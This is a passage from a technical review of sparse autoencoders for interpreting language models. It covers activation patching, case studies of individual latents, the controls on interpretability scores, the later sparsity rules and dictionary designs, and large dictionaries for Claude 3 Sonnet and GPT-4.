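Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the scoring was fair. When they used only random fragments in step 3, scores fell for every method, but the latents still scored higher than the others, especially in the early layers. Thresholds might also have given latents an unfair advantage, since a principal component has no threshold and counts as active on half of the space. To test this, they counted only the strongest few PCA or ICA directions for each activation, matching the average number of active latents. This closed only a small part of the gap.

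Dictionaries with fewer latents than the activations have dimensions scored about as well on interpretability as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. High interpretability scores therefore don't require an overcomplete dictionary, and they are not by themselves evidence for superposition. A larger dictionary explains more of the activations with latents that are about equally interpretable.

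### Patching latents

Cunningham and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses a direction, which scores based on text cannot show. In activation patching, researchers replace part of a model's activation on one input with the corresponding part from another and see how the output changes.

One of the studies used a task called indirect object identification. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". A second version of the sentence, the target, replaces "Bob" with another name, such as "Vanessa". The aim is to make the model's predictions match those for the target by changing as little as possible inside the model while it processes the first sentence.

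The procedure starts by running the model on both sentences and encoding the activations at one layer into latents. Let cⱼ be the strength of latent j at some token of the first sentence, c̄ⱼ its strength at the same position in the target, and dⱼ its direction. For a chosen set F of latents, the patched activation is

h′ = h + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ, summed over the latents j in F.

For example, if a latent has strength 3 in the first sentence and 0 in the target, the patch subtracts three times the latent's direction. The model then runs its remaining layers on the patched activations. Cunningham and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far the resulting predictions were from those for the target.

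The order in which the researchers patched the latents matters, because a poor order would make any method look inefficient. They used the Automated Circuit Discovery algorithm to rank the latents by how much each one reduced the KL divergence, averaged over 50 examples. The algorithm treats each latent's contribution as independent of the others. They ranked the principal components separately in the same way, so each method had an order suited to it.

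At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, patching the autoencoder's latents brought the model's predictions as close to the target as PCA did, with fewer patches and a smaller total edit. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage depends on the penalty. This control makes the result stronger evidence than the interpretability scores alone.

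Sparser dictionaries left the predictions further from the target, even after many patches. Under the formula, a patch changes only what the latents describe, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays as it was in the first sentence. A full set of principal components has no such remainder and could reproduce the target activation exactly. Latents are therefore better than principal components for small, precise edits, but not for complete ones.

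The test also covered only one well-studied behavior, and PCA was the only standard method in the comparison. It left out ICA, whose interpretability scores had come closest to the latents'. Cunningham and colleagues expected similar results on similar tasks because the dictionary was not trained for this one, but said that more work was needed to confirm this.

### An apostrophe latent

They also examined individual latents by hand, looking at the text that activates each latent, its effect on the output and the earlier latents that activate it. Most of the tokens that activate latent 556 in one of their dictionaries are apostrophes, particularly at high strengths. The weaker activations are largely on other punctuation.

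Latent 556 responds to only some apostrophes. Other latents respond to those in phrases such as "I'll" and in words such as "don't". To find out what latent 556 does, Cunningham and colleagues reduced the activation along its direction until the latent was no longer active, then compared the next-token scores. The score for "s" fell most. This suggests that the latent detects the apostrophe in possessives and in contractions such as "let's", where "s" comes next.

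For contrast, they looked for the residual stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes. Apostrophes produced a large share of its most extreme values but very few of its mid-range values, which came mostly from other tokens. Someone who looked only at the top examples could easily conclude, wrongly, that the coordinate responds specifically to apostrophes.

The researchers found this latent by entering a sentence with an apostrophe and looking for the latents that responded most, rather than by picking one at random. The strongest response came from a latent tied to a single unusually large coordinate of the residual stream, and the next strongest from one tied to apostrophes after "O", as in "O'Brien". The example shows that such latents exist, but not how common they are.

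Another example is a latent in the final layer, where the automated scores were weakest. It raises the model's scores for tokens that contain a closing parenthesis. Cunningham and colleagues traced it to earlier latents for things that often appear in parentheses, such as dates and acronyms. They switched off latents in the previous layer, measured how much this weakened the parenthesis latent, and repeated the process further back. So at least some late latents have a clear role, even if it is hard to find with text-based scoring.

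The researchers also tried a shortcut for connecting latents in layers 4 and 5 using only the weights. They passed a latent's direction through the MLP between the layers and checked which direction in the next dictionary the result resembled. They found no meaningful connections, and suspected that a single direction by itself is too unlike the activations the MLP normally receives.

### A one-layer transformer

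Bricken and colleagues chose the simplest transformer with an MLP layer. Its residual stream has 128 entries and its MLP has 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, far more than a model this small needs, hoping this would give it cleaner representations. They then trained autoencoders, each on 8 billion MLP activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

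Because the model has only one layer, a latent's effects are much easier to work out. After the MLP, the model only applies a normalization and multiplies by the matrix that produces the next-token scores. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the MLP's output weights and then by this matrix closely approximates how much the latent raises or lowers each token's score. Bricken and colleagues call these numbers the latent's logit weights. A logit is a token's score before the model converts the scores to probabilities.

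The autoencoder's training does not use the weights after the MLP. So if one explanation fits both the text that activates a latent and the tokens the latent promotes, the tokens are independent evidence for that explanation.

### A latent for Arabic script

One latent responds to text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. To test this more objectively than by reading examples, Bricken and colleagues wrote a formula that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be in Arabic script. It compares the text's probability among Arabic-script text with its probability in the whole dataset. The estimate is easy to calculate because Arabic characters occupy their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters.

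The first test, for specificity, measured how often the text was in Arabic script when the latent was active. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens that activated the latent, about 600 times its 0.13% share of the training tokens. The share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its strength was above 5. Stronger activations also have more effect on the output, so the latent is most specific when it affects the output most. But the weak activations may be a sign that the learned direction is at a slight angle to the true one.

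The latent did less well on sensitivity, which is whether it is usually active when the text is in Arabic script. It missed the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", in five of the random examples, where another latent for Arabic script was active instead. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent is typically active only on the last one. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's strength and the formula's estimate was 0.74. Several latents therefore represent Arabic script, and an observer who watched only this one would miss some of the text.

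To test the latent's downstream effect, Bricken and colleagues first looked at its logit weights. Most were clustered around zero, but the latent strongly promoted a small, separate group of tokens, which were Arabic characters or parts of them. They then subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the model. This made predictions of Arabic tokens worse and improved only the predictions of punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

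Finally, the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and fixed the latent at its highest observed strength while the model continued the text. In this and similar experiments with other latents, the generated text matched each latent's interpretation.

To check whether the latent simply matched a single neuron, Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons whose top 20 examples included Arabic script. They found only one, and only one of its examples was Arabic. The latent's direction has sizable components along 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone studying the model neuron by neuron would almost certainly have missed the latent. In Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, only 4% of the decoder directions were well explained by a single neuron, and 92% were spread over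 more than ten neurons.

Bricken and colleagues ran similar tests on latents for DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew. The table gives each latent's correlation with the formula for its kind of text and with the most similar latent in a second transformer, described below.

| Latent | Correlation with formula | Correlation with best match in second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
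| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The figure for base64 is low mostly because the formula also counts strings of hexadecimal digits, for which the dictionary has a separate latent. These formulas are possible only because the four kinds of text have distinctive characters. Bricken and colleagues said they had cherry-picked latents that would be easy to analyze. A latent for text about fantasy games, for example, would be much harder to test this way.

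### Ratings by a person and by Claude

Bricken and colleagues first tested whether typical latents were also interpretable by using human judgment, which they trusted more than any automatic measure. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed an explanation for each from the text that activated it and the tokens it promoted. He then gave up to 14 points based on how confident he was in the explanation, how well the activating text and the promoted tokens each fit it, and how specific it was.

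The examples came from the full range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their top examples. Jermyn rated 412 intervals of activation strength from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median latent interval scored 12, and the researchers considered a latent quite interpretable at 8. Intervals with higher strengths fit the explanations better.

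This difference is large, and the blinding and sampling make it more credible. However, it is based on the judgment of one person, who had helped write the scoring rules.

Bricken and colleagues then used Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, to rate a larger number of latents. From 49 examples of a latent's activity, Claude wrote an explanation, which it then used to predict how strongly the latent would activate in 60 new examples of nine tokens each. Unlike the GPT-2 study, this test included examples from across the range of activation strengths and examples in which the tokens that most activated the latent appeared in other contexts. An explanation such as "the word 'the'" would therefore score lower if the latent responded to "the" only in writing about machine learning. Claude's predictions were clearly more accurate for latents than for neurons.

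Claude used the same explanations to judge whether a latent or neuron would promote a given token. Half of the tokens were among those with the highest logit weights and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons.

The scores for activity depend on how the test weights its examples. At least half of the examples came from text that the latent responds to, although such text is very rare in practice. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the examples to match their real frequency, many latents' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. The reweighted test is very demanding for rare latents. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000 and its explanation wrongly predicts activity on one in 1,000, about ten of every eleven positive predictions are wrong, even if the explanation covers every real case.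 The low scores show that most explanations are not precise enough to predict a latent's activity in ordinary text, though they may still be useful.

### Scores for models with random weights

A latent can be easy to explain because the text has simple patterns, even if the model has learned nothing. To test for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as code, and the researchers could not make much sense of them.

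Jermyn's ratings favored the trained model, but the median automated score for activity was higher for the random model. The random model had more single-token latents, which were the easiest to explain and predict because they responded to their one token even at the weakest strengths. Among the remaining latents, the trained model scored higher, and the random model's scores were similar to those of polysemantic neurons. In the test on promoted tokens, the median was 74% for the trained model and 50%, the level of guessing, for the random model.

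In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper is a later version of the work on randomly initialized transformers mentioned in the previous section. They used a newer score, in which a language model reads an explanation and judges whether highlighted tokens activate the latent. Trained and random models often had similar scores, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. When they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that a token no longer had a consistent vector, scores fell nearly to the level of guessing.

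Heap and colleagues cite the one-layer study as a case where automated scores did distinguish a trained model from a random one. This is true of the test on promoted tokens, but not of the median score for activity.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained models, but not of random models. So the trained models contained something more abstract, which the average score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues therefore present their result as a problem with the scores, and do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

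A second control leaves the language model unchanged and restricts the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started with random decoder directions and kept each one within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its starting direction during training, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. For one recent type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, explanations of the resulting latents predicted whether a passage would activate them with an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training. When they fixed the encoder directions completely, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The small gap in the first case still means that a high score does not establish that training found the right direction.

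These controls weaken the automated comparisons in both 2023 studies more than they weaken the rest of the evidence. A random model cannot reproduce the Arabic latent's effect on Arabic predictions, and in a model with shuffled weights, patching a few latents would not change the model's prediction from one name to another.

### How much of the layer the latents explain

Interpretable latents would be of limited use if they left out most of what the layer does. The 4,096-latent dictionary recovered 79% of the loss (see the previous section), but this doesn't mean it captures 79% of what the layer does.

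The reconstruction uses every latent at its exact strength, including latents that nobody can interpret and weak activations that don't fit the latent's explanation. Bricken and colleagues also expected a long tail of rare features, so each additional percentage point would require more latents than the last.

A stricter test would replace each latent's strength with the one its written explanation predicts, then measure the loss. The researchers estimated that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices for 100,000 latents and a single text of 4,096 tokens. They did not run the test, so it remained unknown how much of the layer the explanations account for, as opposed to how much the latents do.

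### Matching latents across two models

If latents represent something that language models generally learn, a second model should have similar ones. Bricken and colleagues trained another transformer with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They then trained a matching dictionary of 4,096 latents on its activations, using different tokens than they had used for the first dictionary.

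Bricken and colleagues compared the two models' latents by what activates them. The latents' directions cannot be compared directly, because neuron 12 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the other. They ran both models on the same roughly 41 million tokens and recorded how strongly each latent activated on every token. They measured the similarity of two latents by the correlation between their activations, and matched each latent in the first model with the most correlated latent in the second.

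The median correlation was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons matched in the same way. Latents are therefore more reproducible than neurons, at least between two models that differ only in their starting weights. The comparison favors latents somewhat, because each latent had about 4,000 candidates to match and each neuron had only 512. But two unrelated rare latents would have a correlation close to zero over so many tokens, so chance alone could not produce a median of 0.72.

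Half of the latents had a best match with a correlation below 0.72. Bricken and colleagues suggest that in some of these cases the two dictionaries may have split the same broad feature into different narrower ones, and that in others the models themselves may have learned different features. The correlations don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Two latents can also respond to the same text without having the same effect. The activity of the two Arabic latents had a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. Both latents promoted Arabic tokens, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens were nearly unrelated, and these effects largely determined the correlation between the logit weights. In an extreme case, two latents for the abbreviated name of the journal PLOS ONE had a correlation of 0.98 for activity, but their logit weights were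 negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the period that follows the name in citations, and their remaining weights were mostly noise.

To focus on effects that matter, Bricken and colleagues multiplied each latent's strength on a token by its logit weight for the token that came next. Latents with similar activity were usually similar by this measure too. The researchers concluded that, in one-layer models, correlated activity is a good guide to whether two latents have the same function.

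The result supports the view that latents are more than accidents of one training run, but it is limited evidence about how two models' activation spaces are related. The method pairs latents by their behavior on text. It does not provide a function that maps one model's activations to the other's, and it would work even if no simple one existed. The latents could also be similar because both models learned from the same text, rather than because there is only one good way to represent it. Bricken and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found similar features in other kinds of models, including neurons for base64 and for text in capitals, but these were individual examples rather than a systematic comparison.

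### Small models and larger claims

The one-layer model is convenient partly because its MLP affects the output almost linearly, but this also makes it unrepresentative. Its features are more likely to be directions than those in a model where further layers process the MLP's output. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their findings might be less likely to carry over to deeper models, but cited the work of Cunningham and colleagues as evidence that they would. That evidence is incomplete, because the advantage in interpretability had nearly vanished by the last layer of a small model.

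Scoring larger models is also harder. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, report that scores for neuron explanations in the GPT-2 study dropped sharply as the model under study grew. Neither 2023 study could show whether latents in a large model would avoid this drop, or whether a low score there would result from the latents or from the explanations.

Bricken and colleagues suspected that some polysemanticity remained in the weak activations of their latents, and did not claim that the latents were fully monosemantic. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description, though they thought the similarity between models favored the first view. Cunningham and colleagues hoped the method might one day contribute to a complete list of a model's features, which could be used to guarantee that the model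 would not behave dangerously. Their reconstructions lost too much information to come close to such a list.

It was also unclear how much compute larger dictionaries would require. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large would have a million latents, and its encoder and decoder would have about 20 billion parameters in total. Finding rare features might also require activations from a large part of the language model's training data. Bricken and colleagues thought that training such an autoencoder could take more compute than training the model it was meant to explain.

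## Later sparsity rules and larger dictionaries

Both 2023 studies used the L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage, meaning that latents that should be active are too weak. In 2024, researchers replaced it with rules that decide which latents are active without reducing their strengths. They also trained dictionaries with millions of latents on activations from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and dead latents became a much bigger problem at that size.

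### Four rules on the same values

Take an autoencoder with four latents whose decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose its encoder gets these values on two tokens:

- token A: (3.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1)
- token B: (2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.2)

Token A has one strong value and token B has three. The rest are noise or interference.

With an L1 coefficient of λ = 1, subtracting λ/2 = 0.5 from each of these values and setting any negative results to zero gives the strengths with the lowest loss. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK ranks the values from all tokens in a batch together and keeps an average of k per token. JumpReLU keeps every value above a threshold.

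| Rule | Token A | Token B | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 1 | (2.5, 0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0) | 1.25 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (3.0, 0.4, 0, 0) | (2.0, 1.5, 0, 0) | 1.09 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | (3.0, 0, 0, 0) | (2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0) | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | (3.0, 0, 0, 0) | (2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0) | 0.25 |

Every rule uses four active latents over the two tokens, so L0 is 2 in each row. L1 selects the right latents but reduces the strength of each by 0.5. TopK doesn't change the strengths, but it always selects two latents per token, so it keeps a noise value on token A and drops a real one on token B.

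A single threshold works for these numbers, but in a real model, a weak feature and the interference from a strong one can have the same value, and then no threshold can separate them.

### Gated encoders

An ordinary encoder uses one number both to decide whether a latent is active and to estimate its strength. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier version of the paper cited above on the biases of the L1 penalty, gave these jobs to separate parts of the encoder. If h′ is the activation minus the bias, the strength of latent i is

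cᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ(eᵢ · h′) + sᵢ) if eᵢ · h′ + gᵢ > 0, and cᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The offset gᵢ determines when the gate opens, while the scale rᵢ and the offset sᵢ determine the strength. The gate and the strength use the same encoder direction, so the change adds only two numbers per latent.

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's positive values, so it no longer pulls down the feature strengths. But the squared error can't train the gate, because the gate is either open or closed and a small change to its offset usually doesn't change the reconstruction. The loss therefore has a third term, which measures how well the gate's positive values reconstruct the activation by themselves. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it can't alter the decoder directions. Running the decoder twice increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%.

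Because gated autoencoders take more compute to train, the researchers compared them with ordinary ones that had 50% more latents. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the gated ones needed about half as many active latents to reconstruct activations about as well. In a double-blind study, human raters found the two kinds of latent about equally interpretable, but the study was too small to show whether one was better.

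Training with L1 and scaling up the strengths afterwards only partly solves the problem, because the penalty can also lead training to worse directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested a similar repair in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeping the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed while searching for the strengths with the lowest squared error. The strengths in L1-trained autoencoders rose on average, as expected from shrinkage, while those in TopK autoencoders did not. Even with the best strengths, the L1 autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately than the TopK ones.

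### JumpReLU thresholds

Because its two parts share a direction, a gated encoder is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a threshold for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained the thresholds directly. If zᵢ is latent i's value before the rule applies and θᵢ is its threshold, then

cᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and cᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The loss is the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. On a single token, the gradient of this count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. But the loss averaged over many tokens changes smoothly with the threshold, because raising θᵢ slightly switches the latent off on a few more tokens. On each of those tokens, the penalty falls by λ and the squared error rises. The gradient with respect to θᵢ is the average rise in error minus λ, multiplied by the density of the latent's values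 at the threshold.

Training estimates this gradient from the tokens whose values fall in a narrow window around θᵢ. A window that is too narrow contains few tokens and gives noisy estimates, while one that is too wide includes tokens that a small change in the threshold would not affect. The penalty trains only the thresholds, and the autoencoder's other parameters are trained only to reduce reconstruction error.

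If the decoder directions are perpendicular, dropping a latent of strength z adds z² to the squared error and reduces the sparsity penalty by λ. The best threshold is therefore √λ, since keeping a latent lowers the total loss only if z exceeds that value. With λ = 0.25, this gives the threshold of 0.5 in the table.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations more accurately than gated autoencoders and at least as accurately as TopK. It also took less compute to train than either.

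JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did. These latents tend to be less interpretable, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. Randomly chosen latents from all three kinds of autoencoder were similarly interpretable, so the main gain was in reconstruction.

### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues used TopK because it lets researchers choose L0 in advance instead of adjusting λ until the right number of latents are active. The rule is

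cᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is one of the k largest values on the token, and cᵢ = 0 otherwise.

With TopK, the training loss can be the squared error alone. At the same L0, TopK reconstructed better than the original L1 method, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. It also seemed to produce fewer stray activations. When the researchers explained latents in GPT-2 small with short token patterns, the patterns covered over 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activity for TopK as for L1, with only slightly lower precision.

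A TopK autoencoder works best at the k it was trained with. If it uses more latents after training, its error falls slightly and then rises sharply. Gao and colleagues prevented this by adding a second reconstruction loss with four times as many latents, though this made the autoencoder slightly worse at the original k. They also thought that forcing every token to use exactly k latents was probably suboptimal.

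Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda relaxed this requirement in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest latent values across a batch of B tokens, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. It reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK at the same average sparsity. The researchers did not measure interpretability but expected it to be similar because the designs are so alike.

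With BatchTopK, however, whether a latent is active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the same sentence could activate different latents in different batches. To avoid this, the trained autoencoder switches to a fixed threshold, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. BatchTopK then becomes a form of JumpReLU in which all latents share one threshold.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

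All these rules treat the latents as one unordered list. In a large dictionary, a specific latent can then activate in place of a general one on inputs where both apply, a problem known as absorption. Bussmann and colleagues addressed this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones.

Choose sizes M₁ < M₂ < … < Mₙ, where Mₙ is the full dictionary, and let ĥⱼ be the reconstruction that uses only the first Mⱼ latents. The reconstruction loss is

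L = ‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥₙ‖²

The dictionary sizes can stay fixed or vary randomly between batches. A latent in the smallest dictionary contributes to every term in the loss, while one that appears only in the full dictionary contributes to only one. Early latents therefore tend to represent broad features that help on many tokens, and later latents can add detail.

For example, suppose the activation for a comma is p + q, where p is a direction for punctuation and q is a perpendicular direction for commas, both of length 1. An ordinary autoencoder can represent it with a single latent pointing along p + q and leave its punctuation latent off. Now suppose the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka autoencoder has a punctuation latent but no comma latent. Leaving the punctuation latent off would raise that dictionary's squared error from 1 to 2, so the loss favors keeping it active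 on commas.

The drawback is that training can't fit the early latents to the full dictionary alone, because every reconstruction uses them. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka autoencoders tend to be the best or nearly the best at tasks such as removing a chosen concept, and they continue to perform well as the dictionary grows. But nesting does not guarantee that another training run or a different sparsity level will produce the same latents.

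Nesting changes the reconstruction loss, so it can be combined with any of the earlier sparsity rules. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combined it with BatchTopK to study MAIRA-2, a radiology model.

### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The autoencoders used activations from the residual stream at the middle layer, and kept the ReLU and the L1 penalty. The penalty multiplied each strength by the length of its decoder direction, so that length no longer had to be fixed at 1.

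The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had around 12 million live latents, about four times as many as the middle one, although it was eight times the size.

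Some latents represented much more abstract properties than those in the one-layer model. One responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to other bridges and monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of this and three similar latents, and nearly all the strong activations fit the proposed explanation. They chose these four latents for being easy to explain, so the result does not describe a typical latent. They also found latents related to deception and to security flaws in code, but cautioned that a model can represent lying without lying itself.

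Gao and colleagues trained even more living latents on GPT-4 activations. They trained their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens, using activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its latents were dead, leaving about 15 million alive. In tests without measures to prevent dead latents, up to 90% died.

They credit two changes. Each encoder direction began training identical to its decoder direction, and an additional loss trained the dead latents. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss and gives its formula. The dead latents with the largest values are used to reconstruct h − ĥ, the error that the active latents leave. Training adds the squared error of this reconstruction to the main loss with a weight of 1/32. The dead latents thus receive a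 gradient toward reducing the error, without the sudden jumps that resampling causes.

The reconstruction remained incomplete even with fewer dead latents. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with it, they recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero, but the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The comparison with compute is more informative because zeroing the activations is a very weak baseline.

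Larger dictionaries might not close this gap. The researchers fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results and found that it needed a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. For k active latents, this term is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k), as a share of the variance. It is about 0.20 when k = 32, so if the formula holds, 32 active latents could explain at most about 80% of the variance, however large the dictionary. The remainder might be noise, or structure that is not a sparse sum of directions.

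Better reconstruction also does not always mean a better dictionary. With unlimited latents, an autoencoder could give each activation its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly with k = 1, but we would learn nothing about how activations are related. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a simpler version of a test that Bricken and colleagues had proposed but found too computationally demanding, which replaces the latents' actual strengths with strengths predicted from explanations. For GPT-2 small, they predicted each strength from short token patterns and ran the model on the result. The patterns explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens could, and larger, sparser dictionaries did better. But such patterns can capture only simple latents, and many activations in the GPT-4 dictionary still did not fit a single explanation.

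### Open suites and transcoders

Few outside researchers could repeat training on this scale, and none had access to the activations of GPT-4 or Claude. Open suites, which are collections of trained autoencoders for openly available models, let them study latents without training their own autoencoders. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. *Llama Scope* (2024) provided TopK autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models and adds Matryoshka training. These suites contain too many latents for people to explain them all by hand, and Ognev, Vasson and colleagues point out in *SharedSAE* (2026) that every new model needs its own dictionary and explanations.

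Researchers had not settled on a single sparsity rule by 2026. Ognev and colleagues used TopK with the additional loss for dead latents, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) chose TopK to avoid shrinkage. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used BatchTopK throughout, with a fixed threshold after training.

Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. A transcoder for an MLP layer computes a few active latents from the layer's input vector, then adds up their decoder directions to approximate the layer's output. Its encoder directions therefore belong to the layer's input space and its decoder directions to the output space. Unlike an autoencoder trained on the layer's output, a transcoder also describes what in the input led to that output. This makes it easier to trace latents through an MLP layer, which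 Cunningham and colleagues had tried to do from the weights without success. However, a transcoder may predict the right output through a different computation from the one the layer performs.

### Aligned training

The rules above change how an autoencoder selects its latents. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) instead changes the relationship between each latent's encoder direction eᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, as measured by an alignment score, the dot product eᵢ · dᵢ.

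This score, eᵢ · dᵢ, measures how strongly a latent responds to its own decoder direction. If we add t times dᵢ to an activation, the latent's value before the sparsity rule rises by t(eᵢ · dᵢ). A latent with a score of 0 therefore doesn't respond to the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

A simple case shows why 1 is the natural target. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent, with encoder direction e and decoder direction d, and no offset, bias or sparsity penalty:

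1. The reconstruction is always a multiple of d, so it can be perfect only if the activation is too: h = αd for some positive α.
2. The latent's strength is e · h = α(e · d), which makes the reconstruction α(e · d)d.
3. This equals αd only if e · d = 1.

The two directions can differ. In the earlier example with two overlapping features, d₁ was (1, 0) and the best encoder direction was (1, −0.577). Their dot product is 1, although they are 30 degrees apart.

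The argument is less exact for a real latent. A ReLU latent with a score of 1 and an offset of −0.2 outputs only 0.8 for a feature of strength 1. A score slightly above 1 would correct this, but only at that one strength.

In ordinary autoencoders for several models, Brzozowski and Chung found that the alignment scores formed two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. The scores had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely each latent's direction matched its nearest counterpart in a second, larger dictionary. This is evidence that well-aligned latents are more likely to reappear in another run, though the two dictionaries differed in size as well as in random starting weights. The correlation with automated interpretability scores was only 0.32. In a linear fit, alignment therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in how closely latents matched, but only about 10% of the variation in interpretability.

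Aligned training holds every score at exactly 1. For each latent, it learns an unrestricted vector a and calculates the encoder direction as

e = a + ((1 − a · d)/‖d‖²)d

The added term adjusts only the part of *a* that lies along *d*, so the rest can still vary to avoid interference from other features. Tying the weights, as Cunningham and colleagues did, prevents this. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests, tying reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

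In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, aligned training improved reconstruction at the same L0. It also cut the share of dead latents in the smallest ReLU dictionaries from about 20% to nearly zero, and it helped TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders. Two aligned runs with different random starting weights learned more similar decoder directions than two ordinary runs did. This is more direct evidence about stability than the correlation of 0.65.

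The evidence on interpretability is weaker. The correlation of 0.32 comes from ordinary autoencoders, where a low score may be a symptom of a bad latent rather than its cause. If so, forcing the score to 1 would not make the latent interpretable. One test examined whether researchers could remove one attribute, such as gender, from a classifier that predicts another, such as profession. Aligned training did better than ordinary training on Pythia, but slightly worse on Gemma when few latents were active. Whether the gains carry over to much larger models is still unknown.

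## Where the separation fails

The sparsity rules of 2024 reduced shrinkage, but dictionaries are still trained to reconstruct each activation accurately from few active latents. A dictionary can do this well without giving each of the model's features its own latent. Several of the method's failures follow from this objective, so they would occur even if training found the dictionary that best met it.

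### Splitting

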